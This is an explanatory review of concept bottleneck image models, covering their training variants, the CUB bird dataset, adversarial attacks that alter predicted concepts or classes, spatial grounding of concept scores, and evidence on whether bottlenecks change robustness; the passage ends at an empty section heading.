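# Robustness and Spatial Grounding of Concept-Based Image Models

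## What does a concept-based image model do, and what can go wrong with its concepts?

A concept-based image model is a classifier that first scores an image for named attributes, called concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "grey forehead", and then predicts the image's class from those scores. An ordinary neural network predicts the class through thousands of internal numbers with no agreed meaning. In a concept-based model, one layer holds the concept scores, so a birdwatcher or radiologist can read them, correct any they see are wrong, and have the model predict the class again.

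Using concepts in an image model is only worthwhile if the score labelled "hooked beak" tracks hooked beaks. Since 2021, researchers have found that some concept scores change when someone alters the image too slightly for people to see, and that some depend on a part of the image unrelated to the concept.

### From a photograph to a class

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). It builds on systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals through attributes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and a simple method. They resize one layer of a neural network to have one unit per concept, then train each unit to match its concept.

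Suppose the input is a photograph of a crow. It arrives as an array $x$ of pixel values. The concept predictor $g$ (for birds, Koh and colleagues used an image network of the Inception-v3 type) computes one real number per concept, a logit, and the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a concept score between 0 and 1. The crow might get 0.97 for "black wing", 0.95 for "black beak" and 0.02 for "red belly". The label predictor $f$ takes the whole list. In the bird model it is a single linear layer: for every species it multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results, and the species with the largest total becomes the prediction. In symbols,

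$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The image can influence the class only through the concepts, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. Correcting a concept can therefore change the predicted class. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from "medium" to "large", with every other concept left the same, may change the model's answer from "crow" to "raven". Replacing a predicted concept score with a corrected one is called an intervention.

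Training needs images with two kinds of label, the class $y$ and a list of concept labels $c_1,\dots,c_k$, each 0 or 1. Two losses measure the errors on one image:

$$L_Y = \ell_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big), \qquad L_C = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

The task loss $L_Y$ is large when the model gives the true species a low probability. The concept loss $L_C$ adds up the errors on the individual concepts, usually with the cross-entropy $-[c_j\log\hat c_j+(1-c_j)\log(1-\hat c_j)]$, where $\hat c_j$ is the score for concept $j$. A wrong score near 0 or 1 adds far more to this loss than a wrong score near 0.5.

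Sequential training minimises $L_C$ over the training images to obtain $g$, freezes $g$, and then minimises $L_Y$ to fit $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the class loss. At $\lambda=0$ the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary classifier. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training. Independent training fits $f$ on the true concept labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out the drawback that $f$ must then use predicted concepts at test time, which it was not trained on.

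In joint training, the species error also updates the concept predictor, so the score for "hooked beak" can drift towards whatever helps to tell species apart. But joint training predicted species more accurately in Koh and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, with an error of 19.9% against 24.3% for sequential training. The concept error was about 3% with both methods. A comparable network without concept labels had a species error of 17.5%. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a joint CBM on a ResNet18 network and got 72.6% of species and 94.8% of concepts right.

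### Four variants

A single number per concept is a narrow channel, and the concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues widens it. For each concept $i$ the network computes two vectors, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and from the pair a probability $\hat p_i$, which is the score a person reads. The label predictor receives the mixture

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^-.$$

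A person intervenes by setting $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, so that only the matching vector goes through. Joint training includes random interventions so that the model learns to respond to them. Saralajew and colleagues measured 76.9% species accuracy for a CEM, about four points more than for the plain CBM with the same ResNet18 network. The vectors can also carry class information that the scores do not show, which is a form of leakage.

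Probabilistic CBMs deal with ambiguity. When a beak is in shadow or behind a leaf, a plain CBM still returns one definite number for it. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) represent each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, which gives an uncertainty for each concept and, from these, an uncertainty for the class. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives a compact version that puts the distribution on the logit. The score is $\sigma(\eta_j)$, where $\eta_j$ is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on the image. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), the uncertainty of Kim and colleagues' model rises when something obscures the relevant part of the image.

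The other two variants start from an already trained network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes the post-hoc CBM, which keeps the network fixed and represents each concept as a direction among its internal features. To find the direction for "stripes", the method fits a linear boundary between the features of pictures with and without stripes (50 pairs per concept in the paper's experiments) and takes the vector perpendicular to it. The concept score is the length of an image's features along that vector, so it need not lie between 0 and 1. A sparse linear label predictor then predicts the class from the concept scores. Where the concepts are too few for the task, an optional extra term predicts the class directly from the features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with concepts alone. The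 extra term restored it to 68.0%, but it also lets information bypass the bottleneck.

A label-free CBM is trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to list the features that matter for recognising each class, then filtered the list, for instance by deleting phrases too similar to a class name. They measured the similarity between every training image and every remaining phrase with CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and phrases in one vector space. They then trained a linear layer on top of the fixed network to output concept scores that follow those similarities, and a sparse final layer to predict the class from the scores. The model identified bird species with 74.3% accuracy. But nobody checked whether each concept was present in each image, so the concept scores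 can be no better grounded than CLIP's similarities, except by luck.

### The bird data

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr. Paid online workers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes in each photograph, in 28 groups such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Five workers per image also clicked on 15 body parts and recorded whether each was visible. The median of their clicks on a part became its keypoint, or position. The keypoints make CUB suitable for testing where in an image a model finds its evidence. Caltech cautions that CUB's test images may overlap with those used to train networks on ImageNet or other Flickr collections, which could inflate the accuracy of the many CBMs that start from such a network.

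CBM research mostly uses a reduced version. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings on more than half of the crows, all crows get the label "black wing". They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. These class-level labels are identical for all pictures of a species, whereas instance-level labels are the marks that a worker made for the individual picture. Both kinds contain errors, but class-level labels can also require a model to predict attributes that the picture doesn't show. For example, a crow photographed from behind still has the class-level label "black beak", and the concept loss penalizes a model that answers "no" because the beak isn't visible.

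### Small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is an array $\delta$ of small numbers, one per pixel value, that someone computes in order to change a model's output on $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed, and a norm defines size. The two common ones are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

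An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each value separately. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 2/255 lets every value move by two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which people normally don't notice. An $L_2$ budget limits the total size of the change across all values. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and if all of them move by 2/255, the $L_2$ size is about 4.06. The same $L_2$ budget would also allow sixteen values to switch from fully dark to fully bright, which leaves a visible speck. Budgets in different norms are therefore not interchangeable, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and $\epsilon$.

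Projected gradient descent is the usual way to search for a harmful $\delta$. The attacker picks a quantity $J$ to increase, say one minus the "hooked beak" score, and starts from zero or from random noise within the budget. The gradient of $J$ shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would help. The attacker moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, brings the result back inside the budget, and repeats. For an $L_\infty$ budget one round is

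$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} J(x+\delta))\big),$$

with a further clip that keeps $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1. For an $L_2$ budget the attacker follows the gradient itself and shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer. The search finds a bad perturbation, not necessarily the worst one. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one proves very little.

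In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked a model's concepts rather than its predicted class, which is the usual target of attacks on classifiers. A concept counts as present when its score reaches a threshold, and they looked for perturbations within an $L_\infty$ budget that push scores across the threshold without changing the predicted class.

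### The right place in the image

For the other kind of trouble the size of a change matters less than its position. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define the local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ of concept $j$ as a minimal set of pixels that suffices to decide whether the concept is present. For "red fruit" in a picture of a bowl on a table, that means pixels on the fruit and none from the table. A concept score has locality if it depends on nothing else:

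$$g_j(x') = g_j(x) \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x).$$

If a concept needs the whole picture, the region is the whole picture and the condition holds trivially.

The word "suffices" in the definition of a local region causes some difficulty on CUB. A bird's head may be enough to identify its species, and under class-level labels the species determines the tail colour, so the head could count as a local region for "tail colour". The region should be the tail, so in practice researchers take regions from the annotated body parts.

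A concept score is spatially grounded if the visual evidence a person would use for the concept drives it, in the place where that evidence appears. This is a stronger requirement than locality. A model that returns 0.5 for "hooked beak" on every image is perfectly local, since nothing outside the beak affects the score, but it is not grounded, since the beak doesn't affect the score either. Computing each score from one small patch of the image doesn't guarantee grounding, because the patch may be the wrong one. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes scores this way, and with class-level labels its scores for wing and tail concepts mostly came from the head.

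### Brittle scores and ungrounded scores

Suppose a model gives a photo of a bird with a plainly hooked beak a "hooked beak" score of 0.95. The score is brittle if adding noise that changes no pixel value by more than two brightness steps lowers it to 0.10, even though the picture looks the same and the predicted species stays the same.

Another model also gives the bird 0.95, but its score is ungrounded because the model computes it from the tail. In its training pictures, the species with hooked beaks happened to have dark tails. Painting over the beak doesn't change the score, but painting over the tail makes it collapse. Raman and colleagues observed something similar on CUB, where a CBM still predicted a bird's tail colour after they had blacked out the tail.

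Two toy scorers show that neither fault implies the other. The first reads only a patch of 32 by 32 pixels around the beak, or 3,072 color values, and computes the logit $z = w\cdot x_{\text{beak}} + b$, where the weights $w$ form a template of a hook. Adding noise of $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the patch lowers $z$ by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, because each of the thousands of tiny shifts lowers $z$. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 2/255, the drop is 2.4. For a bird with $z=2$, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.40, and the scorer no longer detects a hooked beak.

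Suppose the other scorer computes $z = 20\,(0.5 - t)$, where $t$ is the average brightness of the tail. Noise within the budget can move an average by at most $\epsilon$, so $z$ moves by at most 0.16. A bird with a tail brightness of 0.3 scores 0.98 before and after the attack, and an attacker would need a budget of about 51 brightness steps to push the score below 0.5. This "hooked beak" score is therefore very robust, even though it depends only on the tail.

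Brittleness is arguably a kind of poor grounding, since a score that responds to invisible noise is not really driven by the evidence a person would use. But the beak template would pass tests of grounding, because these tests cover or blur whole body parts.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also lists fragility to perturbations and limited semantic understanding as separate limitations, and it discusses scores that do not follow the image region under limited semantic understanding. Its overview credits CEMs with robustness but not semantic understanding, and probabilistic CBMs with semantic understanding but not robustness. These ratings come from reading the literature rather than from measuring the models on a common test, so they support the distinction between the two limitations better than they support the rating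 of any one model.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out either fault. Accuracy is averaged over unaltered pictures, on which the beak template and the tail scorer may both be right every time. Raman and colleagues showed the same with trained networks, using artificial images in which squares and triangles appear at fixed positions, independently of one another, so that one shape can't be used to predict another. Networks of three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy. The researchers then used projected gradient descent to alter only the pixels outside a concept's local region. This changed the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 out of a possible 1 in the seven-layer networks. The main test did not limit how much the pixels could change, but versions with a limit gave similar results until the limit became too small.

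Saralajew and colleagues observe that when real bird images have class-level concept labels, a model that recognises the species can look up all 112 concepts in a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without checking for any of them in the image. Koh and colleagues warned in a 2020 footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed.

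## Can a tiny change to an image alter the predicted concepts while the class stays the same?

A small change to an image can alter the predicted concepts while the class stays the same, because a concept bottleneck model maps many different lists of concepts to the same class. An attacker can therefore change the list considerably before the class changes too.

### Many concept vectors, one class

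Take a label predictor that recognises one species from three concepts $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. It computes a margin

$$m = 2a + b + c - 1.5$$

and outputs the species whenever $m$ is positive. A bird with all three concepts, $(1,1,1)$, has a margin of 2.5. If $b$ and $c$ vanish, the vector $(1,0,0)$ still has a margin of 0.5, so two of the three concepts are gone and the species is the same. Five of the eight possible vectors lead to this species. Two of them, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, don't share a single concept.

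CUB has 200 species, but its 112 yes-or-no concepts allow $2^{112}$ vectors, or about $5\times10^{33}$. Class-level labels give each species at most one ground-truth vector, so training covers almost none of the others. The task loss does not penalise a label predictor that also predicts "crow" for a bird without black wings.

The attack is even easier when concept scores can take any value between 0 and 1. A person reads a concept as present when its score is at least 0.5, but the label predictor usually uses the score itself. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and both $b$ and $c$ are 0.55, which gives a margin of 1.4. Lowering $b$ and $c$ to 0.45 removes both from the list that a person reads, but only reduces the margin to 1.2.

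The general condition for a linear label predictor is simple. Let $w_k$ be its weights for class $k$, and let $m_k$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over a rival $k$. A change $d$ in the concept vector leaves the class alone as long as

$$(w_y - w_k)\cdot d > -m_k \quad \text{for every rival } k.$$

The larger the predicted class's lead over the other classes, the more the concept scores can change without changing the class. But an attacker can change those scores only by changing pixels, and the concept predictor computes them all from shared features, so lowering one score may also change others. Experiments are needed to measure how much small noise can change the concept scores while the class stays the same.

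### Erasure, introduction and confounding

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} G\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max f(g(x+\delta)) = \arg\max f(g(x)),$$

and keeps all pixel values of $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1. The function $G$ measures how much the concepts have changed, and the researchers defined it in three ways:

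- **Erasure** pushes a concept that the model scores as present below the threshold. "Black wing" disappears from the crow's list.
- **Introduction** pushes absent concepts above the threshold. The crow acquires a red belly.
- **Confounding** does both at once, so that the crow keeps its name but gets another bird's description.

The number of threshold crossings gives no useful gradient because it stays constant and then jumps. The researchers therefore optimised a weighted sum of two smooth terms, one for moving the concept scores in the desired direction and one for keeping the original class's score high. Their search resembled projected gradient descent, except that it stopped when the class changed or the noise reached the budget. For erasure, it also stopped once the target concept's score fell below 0.5. The attack requires access to the model's internals. Someone who monitors only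 the predicted classes would not notice it.

### How often the attacks worked

Sinha and colleagues attacked models for three tasks. The easiest was recognizing handwritten digits, with 12 concepts, ten of the form "is a 4" and two for curved and straight lines. The second used CUB with its usual 112 class-level concepts. The third was grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, using ten concepts such as bone spacing, each scored on a scale instead of as a yes or no.

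They drew 500 random test images per task and excluded any for which the model predicted the wrong class or got at most 60% of the concepts right (for the X-rays, the concept criterion was a root-mean-square error of 0.6 or more). The results therefore describe cases in which the user had good reason to trust the model.

The table compares joint and sequential training with a baseline. The baseline is an ordinary attack, run on the joint model, that optimised only the class term. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

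| Attack and measure | Class-only attack | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, digits: targeted concepts removed | 4% | 67% | 44% |
| Erasure, CUB | 1% | 66% | 56% |
| Erasure, X-rays | 0% | 62% | 54% |
| Introduction, digits: new concepts relative to original number | 53% | 114% | 71% |
| Introduction, CUB | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Confounding, digits: Jaccard similarity | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
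| Confounding, CUB | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Confounding, X-rays: average change in concept value | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.06 |

The researchers computed a separate perturbation for each concept and counted it as a success if that concept fell below 0.5 while the predicted species stayed the same. An erasure rate of 66% therefore means that about two thirds of these separate attempts succeeded, not that two thirds of a bird's concepts vanished together. On the X-rays, where no concept is ever simply absent, they counted a concept as erased if its value changed by more than 2. They left the X-rays out of the introduction test for the same reason.

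Confounding is a better measure of how much of the list one perturbation can change. If $A$ is the set of concepts that the model predicts before the attack and $B$ the set afterwards, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A similarity of 0.20 on CUB means that about a fifth of all the concepts predicted before or after the attack appear in both lists. The paper prints this ratio upside down, but only the version used here gives values below 1. Most of the damage came from removing concepts. In a separate table for the joint model, 31% of the original concepts survived confounding, and the new ones amounted to 13% of the original number.

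Introduction was less destructive on CUB. It added a third as many concepts as the bird originally had and left 92% of the original ones in place. The 114% for digits amounts to only two or three false concepts per image, because each digit has only two or three true ones.

An ordinary attack on the class can evidently do a fair amount of damage to the concepts as a side effect. In the introduction test, where attacks had up to 5,000 steps, the class-only attack removed 23% of CUB's original concepts. The erasure attacks had at most 1,000 steps, so the contrast between 66% and 1% is not enough to conclude that concepts rarely change unless an attack targets them.

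### Is joint training more fragile?

Sinha and colleagues concluded that joint training makes concepts easier to attack. They argue that the class loss lets the concept predictor pick up spurious correlations between concepts and classes, which an attacker can exploit.

The erasure results are consistent with this on all three tasks. The gap is widest on the digits, at 67% against 44%. On CUB it is ten points, with standard deviations of 7 and 4 points over three seeds, so chance could explain much of it. The gaps for introduction and confounding on CUB are even smaller.

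Confounding on the X-rays contradicts the claim. It moved the sequential model's concepts by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by only 0.57, a gap much too large to be due to rounding. The concept that moved least shifted by 0.35 in the sequential model and 0.13 in the joint one. A third model, which learned the concepts alone for half of its training and then everything together, fell in between at 0.70.

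Another possible explanation for the CUB result is that the joint model learned the concepts less well. Its concept error was 13%, against 7% for the sequential model, and its concept loss had a weight of only 0.001. Weakly learned scores may lie closer to the threshold, where a small change to the image is enough to erase a concept. This can't be the full explanation, because on the digits both models had a concept error of 3% and the gap in erasure was widest. The safest conclusion is that joint training made single concepts easier to erase in these experiments, but that sequential training shouldn't be expected to protect concepts in general.

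### How tiny were the changes?

The perturbation budgets are the weakest part of this evidence. Sinha and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 for CUB, 30 for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, which can't all be in the same unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the constraint on $x+\delta$ implies, a budget of 0.2 allows each value to change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps, and noise of that size across a whole image would be easy to see.

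The actual changes may have been much smaller, since an erasure attack stops as soon as it succeeds. The stated settings also limit the change to any pixel value to 0.1, because the attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 should therefore make no difference, but the paper reports that it raised the erasure rate on CUB from 65% to 99%. At least one of the settings must differ from what the paper states.

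Larger budgets increased erasure less on the other tasks. On the digits, erasure rose from 53% to 70% as the budget went from 10 to 50, and on the X-rays it rose from 62% to 74% as the budget went from 10 to 20. The researchers acknowledge that the noise becomes more visible as the budget grows. Their experiments show that the predicted concepts can change a great deal while the class stays the same. It is less certain how little noise this takes, and the CUB figures in particular shouldn't be read as results for a budget like 2/255.

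### What it costs to keep the class fixed

The constraint on the class should make an attack weaker, and Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, measured by how much. Zero-shot models recognise classes for which they had no training images. They predict a vector of concepts from the picture and compare it with a list of concepts for each class, such as "horse-like" and "stripes" for zebras. The class whose list points in the most similar direction wins. In symbols, with $\tilde s$ for the predicted vector and $s_y$ for the list of class $y$,

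$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \cos(\tilde s, s_y).$$

This is a concept bottleneck with a fixed label predictor, which picks the class whose concept list is closest in angle to the predicted concept vector. Many different vectors can therefore still lead to the same class.

Peng and colleagues attacked three such models, built on three kinds of image network, with pictures of animals, birds and scenes. Both of their concept attacks push the predicted concepts as far as possible from the original prediction. One may change the class and the other may not. The measure is the mean squared error of the predicted concepts, in hundredths. These are the results for ReZSL, the model built on a ResNet, on classes it had not seen in training:

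| Dataset | No attack | Class fixed, 10 steps | Class free, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 (animals) | 1.60 | 2.21 | 4.41 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| SUN (scenes) | 1.09 | 1.45 | 3.74 |

On CUB, an attack that had to keep the class the same increased the concept error by half, while an attack without that constraint roughly tripled it. Across all three models and datasets, the class-preserving attack added 14% to 44% as much error as the unconstrained attack did on unseen classes. Peng and colleagues call the class-preserving attack more powerful because it is harder to notice, but in their measurements it increased the concept error much less.

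The class-preserving attack also stopped improving early. Going from five steps to ten raised ReZSL's error on CUB only from 0.53 to 0.54, while the free attack's rose from 0.89 to 1.07. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that a fixed class limits how far the concepts can move. That is plausible for zero-shot models, because every concept affects the angle and similar species have similar concept lists, so a large change soon brings the prediction closer to another species. The search method may also be part of the reason. Unlike the objective of Sinha and colleagues, its update rule has no term that raises the class score when it drops, and it ran for at most ten steps, compared with their thousands. A longer search might change the concepts more.

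These modest increases are compatible with the high erasure rates of 2022, because erasure counts the scores that cross a threshold, while mean squared error measures distance. A score that drops from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a full success for erasure but barely affects the mean squared error. Both studies find that the predicted concepts can change while the class stays the same.

Some attacks alter the concepts in order to change the class. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) describes pixel perturbations that do this to a CBM on CUB, and reports that a norm of 0.46 was enough for a standard model. The paper presents the concept layer as an unexplored target, although Sinha and colleagues had attacked it four years earlier. Sinha and Zhang describe a backdoor attack that leaves the image unchanged and substitutes a fixed set of concepts, the trigger, to steer the model to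 a chosen class.

### Same concepts, different class

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) looked for perturbations with the opposite effect, which change the class but none of the predicted concepts. A person would then see the same reasons for a different answer.

The attack works because the label predictor receives scores. If it received only zeros and ones, the attack would be impossible, because the same concepts would always give the same class. In the example from the beginning of this section, the vector $(0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$ has a margin of 0.5, so the model predicts the species. At $(0.6, 0.1, 0.1)$ the margin is −0.1 and the model no longer predicts it, although a person would read both vectors as "$a$ present, $b$ and $c$ absent".

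Opsahl and Antun used projected gradient descent to change the predicted class. At every step, they checked whether any concept was about to cross its threshold. If so, they found the pixel changes pushing it there and cancelled or reversed them. On CUB, this changed the class and kept all the concepts the same for 57.4% of test images, compared with 16.2% for projected gradient descent alone.

The model behind the CUB figure already predicted concepts poorly. For about half of the images, it got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing when most concepts are absent. They blame the dataset's ambiguous labels and built a synthetic alternative, ConceptShapes. Each picture shows two shapes in random positions, and the class is the combination, for example "triangle-rectangle". The concepts are properties such as the colours of the shapes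 and the background. A setting controls how strongly the concepts depend on the class, from not at all (0.5) to completely (1).

The attack still worked on models that had learned these concepts well, though less often. It succeeded on 35.5% of images with 10 classes and 5 concepts, and on 26.6% with 21 classes and 9 concepts. Ordinary projected gradient descent reached 31.4% and 22.5%, so the correction added only about four percentage points. When the concepts are few and well learned, an attack on the class often leaves them unchanged even without the correction.

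Both directions of attack break a rule that connects concepts to classes. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), a position paper, proposes attacking such rules directly. One example is "if it isn't octagonal, it isn't a stop sign". An erasure attack breaks this rule by finding a perturbed image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although it no longer recognises an octagon. The rule "red and octagonal means stop sign" fails when the network still recognises both concepts but no longer predicts the class, as in Opsahl and Antun's attack.

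To search for such images, Dankworth and Schwalbe replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. With one common choice, the truth value of "red and octagonal" is the product of the two concept scores, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The truth value of the whole rule then has a gradient, and any standard attack can push that value towards zero. A linear classifier on one of the network's hidden layers can supply each concept score, so the network doesn't need a bottleneck.

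The position paper also proves that the outputs that break the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign" are a subset of those an ordinary attack on "stop sign" would accept, because "red" and "octagonal" must still be predicted. The smaller set doesn't necessarily make the search faster, but in every one of its outputs the concepts contradict the class. The paper has no experiments. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*, applies the method to vision and language models and retrains them on the results.

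### Concept explanations for ordinary networks

Concepts can also help explain a finished classifier that has no bottleneck. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It finds a direction $v$ for "striped" from example pictures, as a post-hoc CBM does. The slope of the zebra score along $v$ indicates how much stripes matter to the network's zebra predictions. The paper included a small test with adversarial images that the network classified as zebras. Their stripe scores had a different distribution from those of real zebras, and the paper suggests using this difference to detect attacks. An attacker who also keeps the concepts unchanged, as Opsahl and Antun did, could presumably avoid detection.

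Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that TCAV itself is easy to manipulate. They left the classifier and the zebra pictures unchanged and perturbed only the example pictures of stripes, by at most 8/255 per pixel value. This moved the features of the stripe pictures towards those of unrelated images. The stripe score for zebras fell from 0.69 to 0.29 in one layer and from 0.90 to 0.39 in another. The same perturbed pictures also lowered the score in two networks with different architectures. Random noise lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 in the worst layer but made little difference in others.

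The choice of pictures without the concept is another weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that this choice is rather arbitrary yet strongly affects $v$, and they constructed an attack that uses this to push TCAV scores up or down. Tampering with the examples would probably distort the concept scores of a post-hoc CBM too.

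## Does a concept bottleneck make class predictions more or less robust?

A concept bottleneck can make class predictions more or less robust, depending on the perturbation, the training method and the dataset. Published comparisons report conflicting results. Attacks that keep the predicted class fixed measure how far the concepts move, so they can't answer this question. A fair test applies the same perturbations to a CBM and an ordinary classifier and counts how often each model's predicted class changes.

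### Evidence that a bottleneck helps

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, ran such a test on handwritten digits and on CUB. They trained a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network with the same layers. For CUB, all three followed the design of Koh and colleagues, but the ordinary network was trained without concept labels, so the 112 numbers in its bottleneck layer had no assigned meaning. This is a good comparison because any difference must come from the training, not the narrow layer.

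The attacks targeted the class prediction, using projected gradient descent under an $L_\infty$ budget. On the digits, the sequential CBM, the joint CBM and the ordinary network were about equally accurate without an attack. At budgets above 0.1, the sequential CBM was 3.67 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 2.15 points more accurate than the joint CBM.

On CUB, the ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered images and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001, but the sequential CBM was more accurate at larger budgets. At 0.005, it led the ordinary network by 10.7 points and the joint CBM by 9.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps, which is less than 2/255. A budget of 0.001 is a quarter of a step, which would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file.

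The CBMs' advantage on CUB disappeared after adversarial training, which trains a model on both attacked and clean images. The ordinary network was then about 9 points more accurate under attack than the CBMs, and it was also more robust at attack budgets not used in training. It beat both CBMs under two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Results on the digits were mixed. The joint CBM did best against Carlini-Wagner at almost every budget, and the sequential CBM did best against DeepFool at budgets above 0.1.

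Rasheed and colleagues conclude that CBMs are inherently more robust. Their theoretical argument defines a model's vulnerability as the size of the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. For a CBM, the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = \nabla_x g(x)\;\nabla_c f(c), \qquad c = g(x).$$

They reason that $g$ discards variation that doesn't matter for the class, so both factors should be small and their product smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network. But the chain rule splits the ordinary network's gradient in the same way, and the derivation doesn't limit the size of either factor. They assume that the concept predictor filters out harmful variation, which is the claim in dispute.

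They also argue from information theory that the label predictor receives only the concepts, so it can't have more information about the class than the image contains. That is true of every layer in every network, and we can infer little about robustness from it. Even if a layer holds only one bit of information, changing one pixel might flip that bit.

Apparent robustness may also reflect a weak attack. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, retested networks whose training penalises the information that a hidden layer keeps about the image. Earlier work had found some of them more robust than adversarially trained networks. Korshunova and colleagues traced much of this apparent robustness to gradient obfuscation, in which the loss around many images was so flat or irregular that its gradient did not lead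 to harmful perturbations nearby. On handwritten digits, restarting projected gradient descent from enough random points reduced accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, some networks without any defence withstood a 20-step attack better than an adversarially trained network with 45.8% accuracy, but the undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero under a stronger series of attacks.

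These results don't carry over directly to CBMs, which have no such information penalty, but they do show that a network can look robust to projected gradient descent by accident. Rasheed and colleagues used only that attack on their normally trained models, so part of the 10.7-point lead may reflect a weak attack.

### Concepts as an additional target

Sinha and Zhang describe why a bottleneck might make a model less robust. Besides the class prediction, an attacker can target the concept scores, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have. The attacker can change these scores by altering the pixels, or directly with access to the model's internals.

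*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* gives a formula for the direct route. With a linear label predictor, the shortest change to the concept vector that reaches the boundary with a rival class has length

$$\rho = \min_k \frac{m_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2},$$

where $m_k$ is again the lead of the predicted class $y$ over rival $k$, and $w_y$ and $w_k$ are their weights. The norm of 0.46 reported for a standard CBM is a distance of this kind. It measures a change in the concept scores, not in the pixels, and is less than half of what it takes to move one concept from 0 to 1. The model covered only 15 CUB species.

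The same formula applies to the last hidden layer of any classifier that ends in a linear layer. Without the corresponding number for an ordinary classifier, 0.46 doesn't show that the bottleneck made the class easier to change. Giving attackers an additional target doesn't necessarily make the class easier to change either, because an attacker who can alter only pixels still has to influence the prediction through the whole network.

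### A test with generated images

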